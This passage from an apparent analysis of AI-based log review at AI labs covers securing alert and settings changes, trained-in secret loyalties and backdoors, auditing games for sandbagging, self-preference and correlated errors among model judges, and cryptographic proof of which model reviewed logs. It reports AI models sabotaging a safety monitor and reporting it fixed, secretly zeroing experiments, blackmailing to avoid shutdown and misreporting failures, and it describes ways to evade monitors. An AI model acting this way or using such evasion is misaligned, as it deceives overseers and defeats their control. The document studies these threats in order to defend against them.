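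The power to close alerts needs nearly as much protection as the reviewer itself. No one should be able to close an alert about their own sessions or those of anyone they report to. Whoever closes an alert should give a written reason, and a second person should reread a random sample of closures. For the five executives in the example, a second person could reread every closure, because 91 alerts a year is fewer than two a week.

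Anthropic's response is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and to work more closely with the environments' owners, so that the monitors raise fewer false alarms. Stricter criteria would work just as well for alerts about staff. Working with the owners is harder to apply to staff reviews, because the closest equivalent to an environment's owner is the person under review. An analyst may need to ask that person for an explanation, but the explanation alone shouldn't close the case.

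It also matters who receives an alert first. According to the CFTC, Singh added a feature in August 2020 that sent an alert when FTX's software would otherwise have liquidated Alameda's account, to give Alameda time to move assets and avoid liquidation. If a lab sends alerts about an executive to that executive's subordinates, the review could similarly give the executive early warning.

### Rules for changing the settings

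The simplest remedy is to keep every version of the settings, with the author, time and reason for each change. The lab can then test a new prompt before adopting it. At 100 alerts a day, the lab has about 3,000 flagged sessions from the past month. It can run the new prompt on all of them and list the ones that would no longer trigger an alert. If most of those involve one person or subject, someone should ask why. The test takes little work, but it can't show whether the new prompt would miss a kind of problem that the reviewer has never flagged. The history is also unreliable if the people who edit the settings can edit it too.

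A second person, outside the reporting line of everyone under review, should approve changes to these settings before they take effect. For settings that affect executives, this means a board member or someone outside the company. The software that runs the reviewer should reject any settings that lack this approval, because the Grok case showed that staff can bypass a review process.

The main risk is that the second person approves changes without examining them. Security teams adjust prompts and thresholds often, and a part-time director who receives 30 technical edits a month will probably approve them all. Large changes need outside approval whether they narrow or widen the review. Requiring it only for changes that narrow the review would reduce the director's load, but someone could then disable the review by making it produce more alerts than analysts can read. If the reviewer flagged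 1% of sessions instead of 0.1%, analysts would face 1,000 alerts a day, or 250 hours of work at 15 minutes each, and might not reach the important ones.

Labs should also rule out silent exemptions. Executives have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, such as legal advice, a planned acquisition or an investigation into a colleague, but a lab can usually protect it by limiting who reads the alerts while the model still reads the logs. Alerts from an executive's sessions could go straight to a board committee or an outside lawyer. If a lab still grants an exemption, it should record who asked for it and why, set an expiry date, and include the exempt sessions in its coverage figures. An expiry date would probably have ended the contractors' exemption at Anthropic well before eleven months had passed.

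The system could send a copy of each alert about a senior person to a recipient whom executives cannot remove. It must send the copy as soon as the reviewer produces the alert, before an analyst can close it. This is probably the best protection against someone quietly dismissing an alert, and it would require very few resources. It doesn't help when the prompt or threshold prevents an alert, so the same recipient should also be notified of changes to the settings.

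All four measures share a weakness because they depend on the people who run the software that enforces them. If those people work for the chief executive, an outsider needs a way to check that the approved settings are in use.

### Which settings can stay secret

Labs have a reasonable case for keeping parts of the review secret. If staff knew the exact prompt and threshold, a dishonest employee could test wording until it scored 6 instead of 7, or split a task into harmless-looking pieces. Outside attackers using a stolen account could do the same. Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap for a similar reason, because too much detail about its protections would help the people it is defending against. It withheld the known weaknesses of its monitoring partly to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, presumably so that future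 models don't learn about them.

This argument is strong for the prompt, the threshold and any planted test cases. It is much weaker for the number of exempt accounts, the rank of their owners and the rules on who can change the settings. For example, learning that the lab exempts no executives would not help an employee evade the review.

The lab can also show the secret parts to an overseer without publishing them. Sharing them with all full-time employees, as Anthropic does with its unredacted roadmap, would be a mistake here because the staff under review could use the information to avoid detection. Sharing them with a few overseers bound by confidentiality would be less risky.

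An overseer with the full version could also check whether the lab is hiding more than it needs to. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review a draft of the company's August Risk Report. The Next Web reported that the model wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident redacted. The company was free to disregard the criticism and could also have chosen not to publish it.

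## Whether insiders could train a bias into the reviewer, and whether audits would find it

A change to the reviewer's weights is harder to interpret than a line added to its prompt, which colleagues can simply read. Someone who compares two versions of the weights will see billions of different numbers but can't tell from them what the changes do, and honest training will have caused most or all of them. Approvals and version histories can still record who trained a model, when, and with which data. To learn how the model will behave, a lab has to test it, examine its internals or study its training data.

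In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that it is implausible that someone would plant a secret loyalty by writing it in plain text in a system prompt, because they would have to stop everyone else from reading the prompt. Training the loyalty into the model avoids that problem, but the culprit must then get the company to adopt the altered model, which usually takes the agreement of several teams. Getting an altered AI reviewer adopted may be easier if the lab adapts a separate copy of its model for the job and only a few security staff use it.

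Banerjee also argues that a secret loyalty in Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, would have gained an attacker nothing, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to advance anyone's interests much. An AI reviewer seems to be an exception, because a biased one could help an attacker without scheming or persuading anyone. It would only have to give one person's sessions a 5 instead of an 8.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against this kind of tampering, lists insiders among the likely attackers because they have direct access to training infrastructure and data. It says they are limited to their own access and expertise and face criminal prosecution if caught. That description fits a resentful engineer better than a chief executive, who can direct other people's access and expertise. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for AI researchers,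 names an AI company executive as a possible "principal", the person a secretly loyal model serves. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A reviewer could develop a habit like that without anyone intending it, and it would be as damaging as a deliberate bias.

The closest published parallel to a compromised log reviewer involves a safety classifier, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor itself. It cites a 2026 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues used a very small amount of poisoned data to give such a classifier a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The classifier lost so little of its general robustness that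 adversarial testing could miss the change.

### An experiment with a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether auditors would notice a trained-in bias. Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each was meant to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician, and to behave as an ordinary assistant otherwise.

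All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They showed it at most one time in 40 when the user didn't hold extreme views, and one in 100 when the conversation was about a different politician. On ordinary conversations, their output was almost the same as the original models'.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. For each technique and level of knowledge, they collected 30 responses from each model.

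| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus whom it serves | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Everything | Not treated as an audit, since the auditor only confirms a known answer |

Auditors who knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty, but not whom it served, rarely detected it. The best result at level 4 was five detections in 30 direct questions to the middle-sized model, and many combinations of model and technique produced none.

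Automated auditing did little better. Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to probe its behaviour, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals at the first four levels. When given full information, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its runs on the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs even before its loyalty training, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence without an unaltered model for comparison.

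These models differ from an AI reviewer in several ways. They are far smaller than a frontier lab's models, they were loyal to a politician, and none of them read usage logs or scored anyone's conduct. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the training data, though the researchers think an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable. It is unclear whether a bias in a much larger model would be easier or harder to find.

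An auditor of a log reviewer has the big advantage of a short list of suspects. The people most able to bias the reviewer in their own favour are a handful of executives and the staff who train it, so the audit starts at about level 4. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal under each plausible condition and comparing the results, though they expect a broad search to take too many resources. It may be feasible for log review. Five executives and 50 kinds of misconduct make 250 combinations, and running each 20 times takes 5,000 reviews, a quarter of what Tarn's reviewer handles in a day.

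The auditor would invent a log of misconduct and submit it to the reviewer twice, once under an executive's name and once under a junior engineer's. Because only the name changes, this comes close to measuring whether the reviewer is actually independent. If the reviewer missed 70% of cases under the executive's name and 10% under the engineer's, 20 pairs would produce about 14 misses for the executive and two for the engineer. A clean result wouldn't rule out a bias that depends on something the auditor didn't vary, such as the name of a project.

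### What auditing games have found

Researchers also study the problem through auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Simple black-box methods also failed to uncover the objective in a replication that Anthropic later published on an openly available model. An internal feature related to this kind of training was active when the model exploited the flaws, but no team tested whether that would have led auditors to the objective.

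Later games went worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by underperforming. A biased log reviewer would similarly do its job badly whenever a certain person's log came up. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and let the auditors examine them for 160 person-hours. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three others. After 80 more hours in which they could also train the models, they got two right, slightly below the two and a half that coin tosses would average.

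This game may best fit a dishonest insider because, as Taylor and colleagues note, it represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. The team that prepared the models also gave the honest ones odd but harmless habits, which is partly why the auditors accused them. But results from one group of auditors and so few models can't establish an error rate.

Taylor and colleagues had more success removing the sandbagging than identifying it. Training a model on one correct answer to the task restored its full performance every time, though demonstrations from other tasks didn't work. Tarn might therefore be able to repair a suspect reviewer by training it on correctly scored examples of executive misconduct, without establishing that it was biased. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the reviewer.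 Tarn would also need someone who wasn't a suspect to do the training.

The *AuditBench* study is larger, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. Average success ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, and with one such tool the agent succeeded in 58% of runs. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal workings did worse.

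In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to what a log auditor would look for, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary conversation rarely noticed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation as well, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. A similar test might expose a reviewer trained to favour named executives. But on the hardest models in the study, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

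These results make it hard to say how much access to the weights helps. The auditors who succeeded in 2025 had it, but it helped only on some models in *AuditBench*, where the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often used its tools poorly. A stronger auditor might do better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, also warns that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with how researchers trained them in, and that success might not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. The doubt about transfer matters less here than in most alignment research, because an insider's bias would also be planted.

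Black-box audits may also become less effective as models improve. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a biased model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning and how often black-box auditors found it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A biased reviewer that left the bias out of its written reasoning could give a low score with an ordinary explanation.

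The most encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), in which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. They then ran a lighter version of the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs within two hours and cleared two harmless models.

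The agent alone identified only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts but lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them, and the researcher found it by reading the most suspicious ones. This suggests that auditors of a log reviewer should read individual cases and not rely on averages. However, the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. The successful auditor was also the Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, and an audit by company staff is of limited use when the suspect is the chief executive.

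### Checking the training data

An auditor who can see the training data doesn't have to guess what triggers a bias. Lamerton and Roger tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, from 1 to 5. They repeated the test on three mixtures with progressively smaller shares of poisoned data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of triggering conversations at every level of dilution.

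| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages fell with dilution because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, not because the monitor raised more false alarms. It wrongly gave its top rating to exactly two harmless conversations each time. The samples should have contained about 12, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. These numbers are too small to be more than a rough guide.

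At a real lab the poisoned share could be much lower. Suppose the 4,000 documents that Tarn's engineer added were among 4 million, or 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 documents would have a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the monitor catches 40% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, Tarn would have to run it on about 7,500 documents to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. One person could read the roughly 150 false alarms in a week, which is little work for a lab. One confirmed document could then lead investigators to the rest if the lab records where its data came from.

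This is probably too optimistic for log review. The poisoned conversations in the experiment encouraged political violence, which a monitor can detect without information about the plan. A training example that teaches leniency towards an executive might look like a reasonable judgment about a borderline case. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade data monitoring. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

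Data checks still look like the strongest test available, so it matters that Anthropic has stopped routinely checking a sample of its data against Claude's constitution. The company's reason was that the check found nothing new. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of retired roadmap targets, reports that a recent re-run also flagged nothing.

The check was fairly weak against insiders to begin with. It looked for egregious conflicts with the constitution that Claude could detect, so Anthropic's own model was judging the data used to train its successors. Anthropic didn't say how large the sample was, and a small one could easily miss a few thousand documents. But the company had promised to describe the process in its Risk Reports, which would have given outsiders something specific to question. Outsiders now have to rely on Anthropic's statement that other reviews find the same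 problems, without knowing whether any of those reviews look for deliberate manipulation.

Prevention may be more reliable than detection. Banerjee recommends strict records of where data came from, approval by several independent teams before a new model becomes the main one, and an unalterable record of those approvals that outsiders can audit. Banerjee thinks these measures mostly need engineering work, whereas auditing models and filtering data still need a lot of research. The auditing games support that view. Like separation of duties in general, the measures would restrain an engineer at Tarn but not the chief executive.

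### Whether the reviewer could refuse

A lab might instead hope that its model would refuse to hide misconduct by the people who trained it. Claude's constitution instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, includes rules that no user, developer or system message can override. If training makes the reviewer follow principles like these reliably, it might raise an alert when an executive tells it to ignore the executive's own misconduct.

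*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for this hope. It tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training an older model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

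Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a small fraction of the data by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This model also did better on a separate, broader audit. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

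Seven months later, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.

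These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training improved scores only on situations like those in the training data, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures. But Lindsey's remark is more recent and covers more than one family of experiments, so it seems unwise to assume that a model that behaves well in a blackmail story will also behave well when scoring a chief executive's logs, which none of these experiments tested. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports that an older Claude model behaved considerably worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A lab that gives its reviewer a new name and a narrow role might therefore weaken the character it is relying on.

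Even training that generalised perfectly would protect mainly against bad instructions. It would protect less against someone who controls the training, because that person can also change the reviewer's values or write a new constitution. It would also do little against instructions that look legitimate. If the reviewer is told that an executive's sessions concern a confidential acquisition, for example, it usually has no way to check.

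A reviewer that acts on its own values also creates a new risk. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models secretly interfered with AI research they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful and admitted it only when asked directly. A reviewer that behaved similarly could secretly change the scores of people whose projects it disliked. If a reviewer objects to its instructions, it should say so openly in an alert to someone outside the reporting line of whoever wrote the instructions.

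## Shared errors between a model, its relatives and its rivals

An AI reviewer can miss misconduct even if nobody has tampered with it. The lab's own model writes much of a usage log, so a reviewer from the same family (models that one company builds from shared designs and data) is partly grading its own output, and may grade it too generously. If the reviewer also has the same blind spots as the agent in the log, it will tend to miss the requests that the agent should have refused but didn't.

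### Whether models go easy on their own work

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (LLM stands for large language model), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those of other models or people. All three disproportionately favoured their own. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when the researchers trained the other two models to recognise their own work better, their preference for it grew in proportion. These models are long out of date, and their choices were unstable. When the two summaries swapped places, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time, and even GPT-4 reversed 25% of the time.

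A model's preference for its own answers is justified when those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when stronger models got an answer wrong, they were more biased in its favour than weaker models were. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse. These findings are a concern for log review, where the rare cases that the agent got wrong matter most.

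Whether an AI judge is right to prefer AI work depends on the task. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, but so did former journal editors, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge's preference for AI output would be harder to justify on those tasks.

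*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of Epoch's tests that a log reviewer would need to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer with the same tendency could read the log and accept that finding.

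*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to log review. It kept the action the same and changed only how the model encountered it. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code changes and agents' actions. In one format, the model rated the action in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from a user. In the others, the model rated the action in the same conversation where it had just taken it, or appeared to have taken it.

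Models were more lenient when they rated their own work just after producing it than when they rated it in a new conversation, especially if the work was bad. In a new conversation, a working code change would be rated above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its change in the same reply that produced it. In another test, the model became five times as likely to approve an insecure change that comments planted in the code had induced it to make. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the leniency.

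Tarn's reviewer reads each log in a new conversation, so it should avoid most of this bias. The bias would return if Tarn saved money by asking each agent, at the end of a session, whether anything concerning had happened. Tests on invented logs probably wouldn't reveal it, because it often disappears when the model didn't produce the action itself. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be in a session lasting hours.

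In the same study, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a code change typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, tested ten newer models from nine developers and found that labels bias judges in both directions. Removing model names from logs before the review is easy and seems worth doing.

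### How often rival models make the same mistakes

A lab could avoid self-review by using another company's model, but that model may still think much like its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how far their answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

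The expected figure is for two independent models with the same accuracies, so a score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Higher scores mean the models' mistakes overlap more.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes,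 even when they came from different developers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42% compared with 13%. Being from the same company raised the rate by only two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Accuracy mattered at least as much as company on the first leaderboard, where pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors. A lab would want one of the best rival models as a second reader, but those are the most likely to share its own model's mistakes.

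More recent studies mostly confirm that errors overlap, but disagree about how much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine votes were therefore worth 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* votes with average correlation *r*. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

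*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap. Its ten openly available models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.2. But changing the model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point) did not eliminate the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much more overlap when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

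Some error patterns in multiple-choice tests may be artefacts. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. This is a reason to be careful with leaderboard results, but it doesn't explain overlapping errors in forecasts.

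None of these studies used logs of staff conduct. Kim and colleagues probably came closest when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted particular jobs, since this at least involves judging people from documents. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company added 0.02, which could easily be chance. The researchers measured errors against their own ratings of the résumés, so an eccentric human rating would have made all the models look wrong together. That probably makes 0.65 too high, and a lab that used its analysts' decisions as the right answers would have the same problem.

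### What a second reader adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of real misconduct, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap two independent reviewers would have by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared errors, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If each reviewer misses 20% of cases, both miss 4% when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5. In the latter case, a lab that assumed its two reviewers were independent would expect a third of the shared misses it gets.

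The table applies the formula to the correlations above, assuming each reviewer misses 20 cases in 100. The results are only a rough guide, because the correlations come from other tasks and some concern numerical ratings or forecasts rather than missed cases.

| Task | Source | Error correlation | Cases both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | None | 0 | 4 |
| Judging answers, ten open models | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | About 0.2 | 7 |
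| Checking labels, different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9 |
| Relating sentences, mostly different families | Kohli | 0.39 | 10 |
| Checking labels, same family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12 |
| Rating résumés, different companies | Kim and colleagues | 0.65 | 14 |
| Forecasting, different companies | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 16 |

Based on the figures in *SynthAVE*, a second reader from the same family would catch seven or eight of the 20 cases that the first one missed. A rival's model would catch ten or eleven, and a fully independent reader would catch 16. The rival's model is the better choice, but it would catch only about three more cases in 100 than a relative would. It would help much more if an insider had trained a bias into the lab's own models, because a different company trained it.

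The same reasoning applies to the agent in the log, since it reads each request before the reviewer does. Suppose the lab's agents refuse 80% of improper requests and carry out the other 20% because they don't recognise the problem. The reviewer then sees completed misconduct only in cases where a similar model has already missed the problem. It misses one of these cases with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is 62% for a reviewer from the same family and 47% for a rival's model, again using the *SynthAVE* correlations. A same-family reviewer that missed 20% of cases in a general test could therefore miss about three times that share in real logs. This is probably too pessimistic, since the reviewer sees the whole session and has instructions to look for wrongdoing, while an agent is mostly trying to finish its task.

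The workload and the share of misconduct missed also depend on how a lab combines the two reviewers' alerts. If Tarn's reviewers each raise 100 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.34, about 34 alerts will coincide. Checking every session that either reviewer flags would mean 166 alerts a day and about 41 hours of work, up from 25 hours with one reviewer. Checking only the sessions that both flag would cut the work to about nine hours, but Tarn would miss 31% of misconduct, more than with one reviewer. Kohli found that a majority vote of nine models also did no better than the best single model, apart from a 0.2-point lead on one dataset that was within the noise.

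Labs should also be careful about what they conclude when several models find nothing. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

A lab can use planted cases of invented misconduct to measure the correlation *r* between its own reviewers' misses, rather than borrow a figure from shopping data. Suppose two reviewers read 200 planted cases, each misses 40, and both miss the same 18. The joint miss rate is 9%, so *r* is (0.09 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.3. With so few cases, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.06 to 0.56, and even 1,000 cases would narrow that only to between 0.2 and 0.43. People should write at least some of the cases, because a set written entirely by the lab's own model will probably leave out the kinds of misconduct that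 the model doesn't recognise.

### The case for the lab's own model

The calculations so far have assumed that a rival's model would read the logs as well as the lab's own. But the lab's model may be better than any outside model at interpreting its own output, the lab's code and the staff's jargon. Suppose a Tarn engineer tells an agent to "rerun the March evals with the gate off". This could be a standard comparison or a way to skip a safety check, depending on what "the gate" means at Tarn. An outside model without that context might flag hundreds of harmless sessions, or learn to ignore the phrase and miss a session in which someone did skip a safety check.

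The published support for this is indirect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models that are better at a task also judge it better. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If a lab's newest internal model is more capable than anything its rivals sell, a rival's model may struggle to follow some of the work in the logs. But both findings are about general ability, not familiarity with one company's code, and there seems to be no published test comparing a lab's model with an outside model on the same internal logs.

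Of the two advantages, background knowledge is easier for an outsider to match, because nothing similar to briefing materials would make a weaker model more capable. A glossary, job descriptions and access to the code would probably make up for much of the missing background, though sharing them would sacrifice some confidentiality.

Even so, a second reviewer can be noticeably worse than the first and still be useful. If two reviewers miss shares *p* and *q* of cases, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With the *SynthAVE* correlations, a home model that misses 20% of cases and a rival's model that misses 30% would together leave 12% undetected. Two home models that each miss 20% would leave about the same share. The home model's better understanding is therefore a good reason to use it for the first reading, but a much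 weaker reason to use it for the second.

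## Proving which model did the review and that the logs are complete

Testing a reviewer model achieves little if a different model then reviews the logs. At Tarn, the head of security chooses which checkpoint runs, so an outsider who saw excellent test results would still have to trust that the tested model was the one that reviewed an executive's log. Cryptography can replace some of this trust, but it has to establish both that the named model, unaltered, produced each review and that every session was reviewed.

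### From commitment to witness

A system that outsiders could check would work roughly like this:

1. Before the reviewer starts work, the lab gives outsiders a hash, or short fingerprint, of its weights and another of its instructions and settings. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash, so the lab has now committed to one model without revealing it.
2. Each time the reviewer reads a log, the server writes a short record containing the hashes of the weights, the instructions, the log and the reply. It signs the record with a secret key.
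3. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with those the lab committed to.
4. The record goes into an append-only log, to which people can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection.
5. Outside witnesses regularly receive a hash that represents the whole log at that moment.

Software computes this last hash by hashing the records in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Altering any record changes the root. For Tarn's 20,000 daily reviews, proving that a review is in the log takes only 15 hashes, or about 480 bytes. *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, uses a similar structure for records of inference (running a trained model).

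If Tarn held the only copy of the root, it could rewrite the log and compute a new root unnoticed. A regulator and a university would notice the change if they each received the root every few minutes and compared what they received. If they didn't compare, Tarn could send each of them the root of a different log. Neither ever sees the log's contents, so the lab gives up little confidentiality.

The signature is the weakest step. It shows that someone with the key signed the record, but a person who controls the server could run a different model and still sign a record containing the committed hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating it is supposed to reveal. Other evidence must show that the committed weights produced the reply.

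### Running the review again

The simplest way to check which model did the review is to repeat it. Someone with a trusted copy of the weights gives the model the same log and instructions and compares the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, designed to catch a hacked server that leaks a model's weights by hiding them in its replies. The lab logs every input and output, and the seed that determines the model's random choices. A separate server then recomputes a random sample of the outputs, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

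Even when a reply really came from the claimed model, recomputing it often doesn't give an exact match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four open models and found that between 41% and 87% of such replies differed from the recomputed version in at least one token (a word or part of a word). Most of these differences occur where two tokens were almost equally likely, so a checker can look for mismatches that rounding can't easily explain.

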